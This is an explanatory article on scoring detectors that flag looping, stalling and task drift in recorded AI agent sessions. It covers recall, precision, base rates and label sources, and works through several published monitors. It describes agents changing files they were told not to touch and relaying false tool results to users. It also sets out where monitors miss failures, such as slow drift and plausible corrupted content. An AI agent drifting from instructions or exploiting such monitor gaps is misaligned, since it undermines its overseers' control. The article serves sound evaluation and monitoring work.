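# Scoring an agent-misbehaviour detector on recorded sessions: recall, precision and missing ground truth

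## What is being scored, and what recall and precision mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A session is the record of one run, from the first instruction to the last action (papers also call it a trajectory, trace or episode). A step is one action and its result. A misbehaviour detector reads the session and raises an alarm when the agent loops, stalls, drifts from its task or gives up without saying so. The detector may be a ten-line rule, a statistical model or a second language model. The scorer compares the detector's alarms with labels, which are verdicts on the same sessions, and treats the labels as true.

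In this invented session, a coding agent is told to make one failing test pass and to change nothing outside the file `dates.py`.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens `dates.py` | 120 lines of code |
| 2 | runs the test | fails: expected 53, got 1 |
| 3 | edits line 41 of `dates.py` | saved |
| 4 | runs the test | fails: expected 53, got 1 |
| 5 | runs the test | fails: expected 53, got 1 |
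| 6 | runs the test | fails: expected 53, got 1 |
| 7 | opens `dates.py` | 120 lines, with the edit |
| 8 | lists the folder | 14 files |
| 9 | opens `dates.py` | 120 lines, as at step 7 |
| 10 | rewrites the opening of `README.md` | saved |
| 11 | renames a setting in `logging.yaml` | saved |
| 12 | edits line 44 of `dates.py` | saved |
| 13 | runs the test | passes |

### Repetition, stalling and drift

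Steps 4 to 6 show repetition, in which the agent does the same thing again and gets the same result. Published rules set different thresholds for flagging it. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on training agents out of loops, counts a step as a repeat if an identical tool call has already returned an identical result earlier in the session. By that rule the loop begins at step 4, even though a careful programmer would also rerun a test after an edit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call in three or more consecutive turns, whatever the result, which puts the alarm at step 6. The coding harness (the program that executes the model's tool calls) in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight failing ones, so it would not intervene here.

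*CURA* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a desktop computer, tried a looser rule that looks for recurring triples of actions over a long stretch. The rule agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long sessions. It gives false alarms on naturally repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one by one, and it misses agents that try one wrong approach after another without ever repeating a sequence.

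An agent of that last sort is stalling, which means it keeps acting but gets no closer to its goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests picking a measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests, and declaring stagnation when it has not improved for some number of steps. *LocalLSTC* (2026), which deals with agents that work through a graphical interface, looks for three consecutive steps without a change under the same subgoal. In the invented session, steps 7 to 9 change nothing, but if passing tests are the measure, the stall runs from step 2 to step 12 and includes all of the repetition. Where a stall begins depends on how progress is measured, and an agent that is reading code to understand it looks idle by most measures.

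Drift is a departure from the task that the user set. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents, divides "specification drift" into failing to follow instructions and making changes that nobody requested. Steps 10 and 11 are unrequested changes. Editing a README is normal work, so a detector has to compare the steps with the user's instruction to recognise them as misbehaviour.

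### Looping and still succeeding

The invented agent passes its test at step 13. A benchmark that checks only the test result would count the session as a success, although the agent looped, stalled and altered two files it had been instructed not to change. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two real sessions on the same task from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Both agents solved the task, but one took 10 steps with no failed actions and the other took 49 steps with repeated failures.

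*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides counts for text games, not coding. Its agent was Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. Jev could take at most 100 actions per game. The table sorts its 334 sessions, and some of the cells were calculated by subtraction from the paper's success rates.

| Game | Looped, failed | Looped, succeeded | No loop, failed | No loop, succeeded |
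|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 30 | 14 | 0 | 90 |
| MapReader (navigation) | 61 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| TextWorld (cooking) | 44 | 7 | 2 | 47 |

Nearly every failure involved a loop, but 24 of the 159 looping sessions still succeeded. The setting probably explains part of this close overlap between looping and failure. An agent that cannot finish a small game keeps acting until it has used its hundred actions, and eventually repeats one. A coding agent can declare itself finished at any time, so there is little reason to expect the same overlap there.

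Suppose someone scores a perfect loop detector with outcome labels, which record whether the task succeeded, not how the agent behaved. 24 of the detector's 159 alarms would count as wrong, even though each one correctly identified a loop. The scorer therefore has to decide what "bad" means before doing any of the arithmetic below.

### Four cells and the figures that come out of them

Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, and a detector flags 80 sessions, 40 of them correctly. Each session falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it contains misbehaviour and whether the detector flagged it.

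| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 hits | 40 false alarms | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 misses | 910 correct silences | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of truly bad sessions that the detector flags: 40/50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are truly bad: 40/80, or 50%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good sessions that the detector flags: 40/950, or 4.2%.
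- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.62. It takes no account of correct silences.

Recall and the false-positive rate each stay inside one column of the table, so the proportion of bad sessions (the prevalence) does not enter into them. Precision runs along a row and mixes the columns. Keep recall at 80% and the false-positive rate at 4.2%, and let only 10 of the 1,000 sessions be bad. The detector now makes 8 hits and about 42 false alarms, and precision falls to about 16%. F1 falls with it, from 0.62 to 0.27. The detector is the same one. In general, with recall $R$, false-positive rate $F$ and prevalence $\pi$,

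$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

The same formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds that an alarm is right equal $R/F$ times the odds that a session is bad. For this detector $R/F$ is 19. With 50 bad sessions and 950 good ones, the odds that a session is bad are 1 to 19, so an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong. With 10 bad sessions and 990 good ones, the odds that an alarm is right are 19 to 99, which gives the 16% precision. On a test set where half the sessions are bad, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

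The text-game sessions above are such a test set, with loops in 48% of them. Loops seem to be much rarer in production. Nanda and colleagues found them in 5.21% of roughly 43,000 sessions at Meta, unrequested changes in 6.62%, and at least one of their four categories in 29.2%. These rates are estimates, because language-model classifiers did the counting. An engineer can learn very little from precision on a balanced test set about what share of production alarms will be correct, unless the paper also gives recall and the false-positive rate, which are enough to recompute precision for another prevalence.

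Many detectors give each session a score, and a threshold then turns the scores into alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is also independent of prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but misleading for anyone who wants to use one. For a plain yes/no detector it reduces to $(1 + R - F)/2$, so the example scores 0.88 both when half of its alarms are right and when only one in six is.

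### Accuracy when most verdicts are "no"

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In the example it is (40 + 910)/1,000, or 95%. A detector that never raises an alarm also scores 95%, because it gets all 950 good sessions right, but its recall is zero and its precision is undefined because there are no alarms to divide by. If only 10 of the 1,000 sessions were bad, that detector would score 99% and the working one 95.6%.

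Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a figure of this size in *AutoRAS*. AutoRAS automatically designs teams of language-model agents. Its monitor, GPT-4o-mini by default, reads each execution log and answers yes or no for each of nine types of failure, including step repetition and task derailment. To check the monitor, the researchers annotated 100 sessions by hand for all nine types. The monitor agreed with 94.89% of the resulting 900 judgments, so it got 854 right and 46 wrong.

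The paper does not report the monitor's recall or precision, or how many of the 900 human verdicts were "yes". Without that count, nobody can work out what always answering "no" would have scored. It would have matched the monitor's score if 46 verdicts (5.1%) were "yes", beaten it if fewer were, and fallen short if more were. The true rate may be about 11%, because in a separate experiment the team replaced the monitor with random answers that were "yes" that often. At that rate, always answering "no" would score 89%, and the real monitor would be clearly better. But Yue and colleagues do not say that they took the 11% from the annotations, so we cannot tell whether the monitor does better than always answering "no".

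*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audits a rule that looks for a good behaviour, whether an agent re-checks the result of a tool. The rule agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 sessions, or 82.7%. The reviewer had answered "no" on 75 of the 81, so always answering "no" would have reached 92.6%. The rule had 4 hits, 2 misses, 12 false alarms and 63 correct silences, which gives a recall of 67% and a precision of 25%. It treats any repeated calculator call as a check, so it wrongly counts agents stuck in a loop as re-checking their results. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance given how often each says "yes"; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The rule's kappa is 0.29, a much more accurate summary of its performance than 82.7%.

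### Sessions, episodes and steps

These figures also change with the unit of counting. Suppose a detector raises one alarm in the invented session, at step 6. If we count by session, it has found the only bad session, so recall is 100%. If we count by episode of misbehaviour, it has found the repetition but missed the stall and the drift, so recall is one in three. If we count by step, with steps 5 to 11 as the bad ones, it has flagged one of seven, so recall is 14%. All three figures are correct, and the most useful measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which sessions to open needs the count by session, while someone who wants to interrupt the agent needs to know how soon the alarm comes after onset, the step at which the misbehaviour begins.

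False-positive rates depend even more on whether steps or sessions are scored, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step has a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a good session of 50 steps, and an 18% chance in one of 200 steps. Two papers could therefore correctly report 0.1% and 18% for the same detector, if one scores steps and the other scores 200-step sessions.

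The AutoRAS figure has this problem as well, since its unit is one failure type in one session. The 46 errors could fall in as few as 6 of the 100 sessions or as many as 46, so the monitor got all nine failure types right in somewhere between 54% and 94% of sessions. Nanda and colleagues count sessions within each category, and their four categories add up to 41.8%, more than the 29.2% of sessions with any misbehaviour, because one session can fall into several categories. A labelling prompt in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by asking a language model both whether the agent got stuck and at which steps.

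### How much a small sample can support

Recall in the example is 40 out of 50, and another 50 bad sessions would have given a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval puts a range around such a proportion. For any candidate true rate $p$, the observed share in $n$ sessions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The 95% interval contains every $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p$ lies within $z = 1.96$ of these standard errors. Solving for $p$ gives the end points:

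$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook interval puts $\hat p$ in place of $p$ in the standard error, so unlike the Wilson interval, it has zero width when the observed share is 0% or 100%.

If the detector catches 40 of 50 bad sessions, its recall is 80%, with a confidence interval from 67% to 89%. Here $n$ is 50, the number of bad sessions, not the 1,000 sessions labelled. With 8 hits out of 10 bad sessions, recall is still 80%, but the interval runs from 49% to 94%, and the other 990 labels don't narrow it. This is the main reason measuring recall takes so many labels when misbehaviour is rare.

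If no event occurs in $n$ independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This is because a true rate of $p$ gives a $(1-p)^n$ chance of seeing no event, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Suppose a reviewer draws 60 sessions at random from the 920 that the detector left unflagged and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Up to 5% of the unflagged sessions, or 46, could still be bad. With 40 hits, 46 misses would put recall at 47%. In the example, 10 of the unflagged sessions are bad, and a sample of 60 would miss all ten about half the time.

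Perfect scores on small test sets should also be reported with a confidence interval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a different kind of detector, which finds unauthorised AI agents on company computers. The detector found all 12 agents in the test, but the paper's exact 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 74%.

Both tools account only for chance variation between samples, and both assume that the sessions were sampled at random. In the audit by Adeniji and colleagues, the reviewer picked the sessions, partly by looking at what the detectors had flagged, and no interval can correct for that kind of selection.

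### Where labels come from

Someone or something has to supply the verdicts that fill the columns of the four-cell table, and those verdicts can themselves be wrong. The usual sources are these:

- task outcomes, such as whether the tests passed at the end;
- planted failures, where the scorer inserts a fault at a known step;
- trusted successes, sessions that the scorer takes to be good, so that every alarm on them counts as false;
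- annotated steps, where people mark the point at which a session went wrong;
- re-execution, which means running the agent or its environment again from some point of the session, whereas replay only feeds the old record to the detector;
- complete human reading of every session in the set;
- the verdicts of a judge, a language model that says whether a session or step was bad;
- human review of the flagged sessions alone, which fills the top row of the table and leaves the bottom row empty.

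## A repetition and stall detector replayed on coding sessions

Task outcomes are the easiest labels to get, because benchmarks already record them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score a monitor that looks for agents repeating themselves or stalling. The monitor reached an F1 of 0.904 on coding sessions. The paper notes that a monitor that raised an alarm in every session would have reached 0.914.

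### From sessions to a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is a set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. Cho and colleagues build one machine from a whole collection of sessions. Their main collection comes from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a software repository by typing commands.

A fixed rule first replaces each message in the log with its type of activity. For SWE-agent, the rule sorts 175 raw commands into a few categories such as search, navigate, edit, execute and submit. Command results reach the agent as messages from the user, so they become `user`. The invented session from the previous section would begin roughly as navigate, user, execute, user, edit, user, execute, user. The rule discards the file names, command arguments and test results.

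The algorithm then puts the sequences into a tree with one branch for each distinct beginning and merges all points that the same activity leads to. Each resulting state records only the most recent activity. The SWE-agent data gives 25 states, one for each of the 24 activities and one for the start. After merging, the algorithm deletes any arrow that occurs only once in the sequences, unless it is the only way out of its state. The algorithm never uses the outcome labels.

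This machine does not distinguish between an agent that reruns one failing test three times and one that runs three different tests. It also does not detect drift, because it treats rewriting `README.md` like any other edit.

### The cycle rate and the "stuck" rule

To replay a session, the monitor follows its messages through the machine one at a time. After a short warm-up it can raise an alarm for any of these reasons:

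- the cycle rate rises above a threshold, 0.778 for SWE-agent;
- the session has visited fewer distinct states than a set minimum;
- the session has stayed in the same state for five or more consecutive steps, which is the "stuck" rule.

The paper does not print a formula for the cycle rate. The simplest candidate is the share of messages that return to a state the session has already visited. With $T$ messages so far and $u$ distinct states,

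$$\text{cycle rate} = 1 - \frac{u}{T}$$

Some of the paper's other figures fit this guess. One group of failed SWE-agent sessions averages 99 in length with a cycle rate of 0.924, and another averages 29 with a cycle rate of 0.755. The formula gives about 7.5 distinct states for the long sessions and 7.1 for the short ones, which is plausible for an agent with so few kinds of activity.

If the formula is right, the cycle rate mostly measures session length. A session that moves among seven states crosses 0.778 at its 32nd message, even if the agent is making steady progress by alternating edits and tests. Cho and colleagues argue that their signal captures more than length, because structural features predict failure on SWE-agent with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.659 for length alone. But that experiment tested a trained classifier with dozens of features, while the monitor has only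 a few thresholds.

The stuck rule probably never fires on SWE-agent. It requires five steps in the same state, and because a state represents the latest activity, that means five identical activities in a row. In these logs, a `user` message follows each command, so the state changes every time. An agent that reruns the same test thirty times alternates between `execute` and `user`. The paper counts no transitions from a state back to itself in the SWE-agent machine, which confirms this.

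### What the replay measured

Cho and colleagues built the machine and set the thresholds on 1,600 of the 2,000 SWE-agent sessions, then replayed the other 400. The label for each session is a true/false field in the dataset that records whether the agent succeeded. 84.3% of the test sessions failed, which is 337 of 400. The paper gives percentages, and these counts reproduce all of them:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
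|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 322 | 53 | 375 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 337 | 63 | 400 |

Precision and recall are both high, at 85.9% (322/375) and 95.5% (322/337), but the monitor also flagged 53 of the 63 successful sessions (middle column), a false-positive rate of 84%.

A monitor that always fires has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of sessions that failed, $\pi$. Its F1 is therefore

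$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.843}{1.843} \approx 0.91$$

The paper also reports a "lift" of 1.02 for the monitor, without defining the term there. In another dataset, SWE-smith, it describes an arrow with a lift of 3.66 "over base rate". 90% of the sessions containing that arrow failed, compared with 24.6% of all sessions (123 of 500), and 90 divided by 24.6 is 3.66. So lift is precision divided by the failure rate. On SWE-agent, 85.9% of the sessions with an alarm failed, compared with 84.3% of all sessions.

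Lift can't exceed $1/\pi$, which is only 1.19 on SWE-agent, so even a perfect detector would have looked unimpressive by this measure. The 95% interval for the monitor's recall is 93% to 97%, and the interval for its false-positive rate is 73% to 91%, so it does flag failures more often than successes. The absence of a flag is more informative than a flag, since 10 of the 25 unflagged sessions (40%) succeeded, compared with 16% of all sessions.

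Cho and colleagues ran the monitor on three more datasets. Two come from tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and the third, SWE-smith, contains synthetic coding tasks. In the table, the failure rates for these three are precision divided by lift, and the last column comes from the formula above.

| Dataset | Failed | Precision | Recall | Lift | F1 | F1 if always firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
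| SWE-agent | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| tau2-bench airline | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| tau2-bench retail | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 | 0.409 | 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 16% | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

The airline result is the best of the four, although its F1 is lower than the one for SWE-agent. The percentages fit 160 test sessions with 76 hits, 24 false alarms, 20 misses and 40 successful sessions correctly left unflagged. The false-positive rate is 38%, and a failed session is about twice as likely to be flagged as a successful one. On SWE-agent, it is only 1.14 times as likely. In the retail sessions, a flagged session is slightly less likely to have failed than sessions overall, and on SWE-smith the monitor flags every session.

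The paper's appendix nevertheless calls the monitor reliable on SWE-agent and airline, and treats an F1 of at least 0.776 as a sign that it works. The main text, however, says that the failure rate dominates the F1 on SWE-agent, and reports an AUROC of 0.66 instead. That AUROC is for a classifier that scores sessions a quarter of the way through, not for the alarm rules. Treated as a yes/no detector, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.56 on SWE-agent and 0.71 on airline.

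### The 38 alarms behind 100% precision

Cho and colleagues also tried the cycle-rate rule alone on SWE-agent, at four thresholds. The counts of hits and false alarms here are again calculated from the percentages.

| Cycle rate above | Precision | Recall | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 287 | 45 |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 220 | 23 |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 131 | 6 |
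| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 38 | 0 |

The full monitor uses a cycle-rate threshold of 0.778, which is stricter than 0.750, yet it catches 322 failures while the looser threshold catches 287. At least 35 of its hits must therefore come from another rule. The stuck rule can't fire, so they must come from the rule that sets a minimum number of distinct states.

The paper recommends the strictest threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, because false alarms are harmful there. All 38 alarms at that threshold were on sessions that failed, which gives a precision of 100%. This is unlikely to be luck, since 38 sessions drawn at random from the 400 would all be failures only about once in a thousand draws. Very high cycle rates therefore go with failure in this dataset, but by the rule of three the true precision could be as low as about 92%.

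The uncertainty matters much more when most sessions succeed. Only 63 successful sessions in the SWE-agent data could have produced a false alarm, so the true false-positive rate could be nearly 5%. If only 5% of sessions failed, a detector with that false-positive rate and a recall of 11.3% would have a precision of about 11%.

Cho and colleagues set the thresholds at the 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the training sessions. But they scored all four on the test sessions before recommending one for each use, and they don't explain how they arrived at 0.778 for the full monitor. The bias from choosing on the test sessions is probably small, since there were only four candidates. They could have avoided it by choosing the percentile on some of the training sessions and then scoring only that choice on the test set.

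### Failing without looping, and looping without failing

These figures all measure how well the monitor predicts failure, not how well it detects looping. The paper's analysis of failed sessions suggests that the two tasks are very different. Cho and colleagues sorted the 1,666 failures in the SWE-agent data by behaviour. In 44% of them, the agent was stuck in an edit loop. The other 56% were short sessions, and nearly all of them ended with the agent submitting an incorrect solution.

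A good loop detector should leave most of those short sessions unflagged, but scoring against outcome labels would count each of these as a miss. If the test set has the same mix, about 189 of its 337 failures are short sessions like these. The monitor missed only 15 failures, so it must have flagged at least 174 of the 189. It could reach 95.5% recall only by flagging many sessions that were not stuck.

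The link between looping and failure also depends on the task. Cho and colleagues counted how often sessions went back to an earlier state:

| Dataset | Returns per failed session | Returns per successful session |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 54.8 | 25.3 |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| AgentNet (desktop programs) | 21.0 | 28.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 6.4 | 9.9 |

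On WebArena, successful agents went back more often than failed ones, so the number of returns predicts failure with an AUROC of only 0.289, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Judged by outcome labels, a loop counter would therefore look useful on coding tasks and worse than guessing on web tasks, even if it counted perfectly on both.

### Repetition that is part of the work

Even successful SWE-agent sessions returned to an earlier state about 25 times each, because programming is largely repeated editing and testing. Loop rules in public software avoid some of the resulting false alarms by comparing an agent's exact calls, which the finite-state machine discards.

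OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default and can halt the session. It looks for the same action ending in an error three or more times, three or more agent messages in a row without progress, and two actions that alternate for six or more cycles. According to an OpenHands page for an older version, when a person is working with the agent, the detector considers only what happened after that person's last message. In the coding agent Crush, *loop_detection.go* checks the last ten steps and reports a loop if the same tool call appears more than five times. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to language models, recommends noting a repeated call at the second occurrence, blocking it at the third and stopping the run at the sixth. DeepEval, a library for testing language-model applications, flags three identical calls by default, and also flags consecutive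 outputs more than 85% similar.

In the invented session, the agent runs its test at steps 2, 4, 5 and 6. OpenRouter's settings would block the call at step 6 if the count starts with the run at step 4. Crush would raise no alarm, because four runs are too few to trigger it. Neither result is clearly wrong, because a programmer who suspects a test is unreliable might run it several times in a row.

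Polling is harder for these rules. Suppose an agent starts a build that takes five minutes and checks every thirty seconds whether it has finished. It makes the same call and gets the same answer, "still running", perhaps nine times. This is correct behaviour, but a limit of three or six identical calls would flag it. Comparing results as well as calls doesn't help, since the results are identical too.

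These cases differ from a true loop because something has happened since the last call that could change the result, usually a code edit in the case of a test, or the passing of time in the case of a build. A detector with access only to the calls and their results can't reliably distinguish the two. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the alarm when a loop is real.

### Labels for the loops themselves

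*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction in its labels. In a "productive cycle", the agent calls the same tool repeatedly and makes progress each time, while in a "bad cycle" it repeats work without getting new information. The team, at IBM Research India, built a stock-market assistant and ran 525 questions through it with each of three system prompts, which gave 1,575 sessions.

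The team labelled a session a bad cycle if it hit the software's step limit. They then read the sessions without errors and added those in which the agent kept regenerating information it already had. This gave 57 bad cycles, or 3.6% of sessions. They counted sessions with merely unnecessary steps as healthy, so the total depends on where they drew the line between a redundant step and a cycle. The paper doesn't report how many of the 57 hit the step limit. Counting steps is enough to find those sessions.

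Their best detector works in two stages. It first lists a session's operations in time order and looks for sequences that recur unusually often. If it finds one, it turns the outputs of related operations into vectors and checks whether the vectors are nearly the same.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent links between operations | 5% | 44% | 0.08 |
| Recurring sequences | 30% | 88% | 0.45 |
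| Similar outputs | 16% | 91% | 0.28 |
| Recurring sequences, then similar outputs | 62% | 86% | 0.72 |

With so few bad sessions, a detector that always fires would have an F1 of 0.07. The combined detector scores far higher, with a lift of about 17. Counting frequent links scores 0.08, hardly better than flagging everything. The paper's abstract uses that 0.08 as the result for structural analysis when it makes its comparison with the combined detector, although recurring sequences alone, which are also structural, reached 0.45.

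Looking only for similar outputs produced 267 false alarms, many of them from legitimate repetition. For example, when the assistant fetched two companies' price histories to compare them, the two long lists of numbers were almost identical as vectors. The check for recurring sequences removed most of these false alarms, and the combined detector produced about 30 in 1,518 healthy sessions.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. George and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the best values on the same 1,575 sessions, with no separate test set. The detector caught 49 of 57 bad cycles, so even without that tuning, the 95% interval for recall would run from 75% to 93%. All the sessions also come from one application with a handful of tools, where an identical output is a much clearer sign of wasted work than it would be for an agent waiting for a build.

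## Planted failures whose starting step is known

Outcome labels don't give the step at which a session began to go wrong. In fault injection, the scorer deliberately causes a failure and so knows its type and starting step without needing annotators. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses this method to score a detector fitted only on sessions without failures. The detector catches between 48% and 100% of planted loops, depending on the collection of sessions, but does much worse on failures that nobody planted.

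### How a failure is planted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran five multi-agent applications. They placed interceptors, small pieces of code, between the agents and their tools. An interceptor can delay a response, replace it with an error, corrupt its content or force the agent to repeat a call. Ten types of fault and five inputs per application gave 250 faulty sessions. The same inputs with no fault gave another 25 sessions.

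When a fault fires, the interceptor records the fault's type and location in a separate file that the detector never reads. An automated check then compares the faulty session with the clean one to confirm that the fault left a visible trace. Some faults barely leave one. For example, when the team added 15 seconds to messages between agents, the faulty sessions ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than the clean session, because the time the agents took to do their own work varied.

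A planted loop must contain at least three identical calls. DeepEval's default rule uses the same threshold, so it would necessarily catch every planted loop. The interceptor causes these loops, not the agent's own decisions, so a detector that finds them all could still miss an agent that loops with slightly different commands.

The known starting step is where the fault was planted, and the agent may not misbehave until later. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tries to change a customer's booking. An interceptor blocks the change but returns "success". At this point the agent has done nothing wrong. It first relies on the false result when it tells the customer that the flight has changed, which it could have avoided only by looking up the booking first.

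He et al. planted faults like this in 1,191 sessions. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it, but the evidence came before the first use in only 17. A scorer that treats the delivery of the fault as the onset does not distinguish these 17 sessions from the other 27. It also labels a session "bad" when the agent notices the fault and corrects it.

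### Surprise and the running sum

Dubey's single-author preprint also tests repairing flagged sessions by rolling them back. It uses 2,823 sessions from three agent frameworks, three small local models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives contradictory counts of how many sessions come from live agents using real tools, with all of them in the results section but 770 in the list of contributions.

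The figures below come from the full text of version 1, dated 3 August 2026. A shorter abstract on Hugging Face's page for *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gives a recall of 71% and an AUROC of 0.872 and attributes both to the 2,823 sessions. In the full text, however, both come from a simulator that generates the detector's input directly, without a language model. Dubey states there that no claim about real deployments relies on the simulator.

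The basic version of the detector turns each step into 43 numbers in three groups, which describe the output text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the action, such as its type, its duration and whether it returned an error. An echo-state network, which has fixed random connections and keeps a fading memory of earlier steps, then predicts the numbers for the next step. Only the network's final linear layer is fitted, which takes 1.7 seconds.

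A step is surprising if the prediction is far off. For each group of numbers, the surprise at step $t$ is

$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_d\left(\frac{\hat x_{t,d}^{(k)} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2$$

Here $x_{t,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the group, $\hat x_{t,d}^{(k)}$ is the prediction of the $k$-th of $K$ networks, and $\sigma_d$ is the usual size of the error in healthy sessions. Each network contributes its worst error, so one badly predicted number is enough to make a step surprising.

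A threshold on single steps would miss a session in which every step is only slightly odd. Dubey therefore uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method from the 1950s for detecting small lasting changes:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa\bigr)$$

The function $z$ rescales the surprise so that ordinary values are near zero, and $\kappa$ is an allowance subtracted at each step. The allowance repeatedly returns the sum to zero in a healthy session, but the sum grows after a lasting change. In this invented example, the change happens at step 4, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 4.

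| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled surprise | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

No step has a surprise above 1.5, but the alarm sounds at step 8. The detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm after it, so here it is 4. If the session had ended at step 7, the detector would have missed the failure.

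Delay can be measured only for failures that the detector catches, so it needs to appear alongside recall. Another of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged 218 faulty sessions, 215 of them within one step of onset, but it caught only 46% of the sessions with corrupted context. Its average delay would look excellent because the average leaves out the failures it missed.

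### Setting the threshold from healthy sessions

Dubey's detector keeps a separate sum for each of the three groups and takes the largest as its score. Dubey sets the threshold from a false-alarm budget, the share of healthy sessions on which the scorer will accept an alarm. He runs the detector on healthy sessions set aside for this purpose, notes the highest score in each, and chooses the threshold that 5% of these scores exceed. Because the budget applies to whole sessions, it already accounts for long sessions having more chances to raise a false alarm.

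This procedure needs no examples of failure, but the quality of the threshold depends on the healthy sessions used to set it. The paper gives 15 as the number of healthy sessions needed to fit the detector. If someone sets the threshold at the highest of 15 healthy scores, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 5% chance of getting a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 18%.

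The false-alarm rate on new sessions can be well over budget. In a comparison with simpler checks, the detector caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy sessions (17%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 29%). If the budget was the usual 5%, chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

### Which planted failures it catches

Dubey reports recall by type of failure for nine collections of sessions, though not every collection contains every type.

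| Planted failure | Recall across collections |
|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Chain of tool errors | 0.17 to 1.00; at least 0.55 on seven of nine |
| Goal drift | 0.66 to 0.86 on four of five |
| Garbled tool results | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document returned | 0.00 to 0.20 |

Loops and tool errors change what the agent does, which the detector measures directly. A wrong document can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, even though its answer will be wrong. The planted drift is an abrupt change of goal at a known step. Every detector of this type that Dubey tried missed slow drift, because each step is easy to predict from the one before. Natural drift also has no agreed starting step to use as a label.

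Dubey tried to catch more corrupted content by adding nine measurements of the tool results, such as how closely a result matches the query. Recall on 313 sessions with corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%. The measurements target the same kinds of corruption that the detector had missed, so this is a result for known faults. They had no effect in the frameworks where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged, and the detector still misses false numbers that look plausible.

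Recall also depends on how many steps remain after onset. Dubey compared the echo-state network with a simpler detector that scores each step separately by its Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far the step is from typical healthy steps. Across 1,002 planted failures, the network caught 645, the simpler detector caught 429, and neither caught 300. The network's recall was higher by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, by 14 points with four to eight steps, and by 40 points with nine or more.

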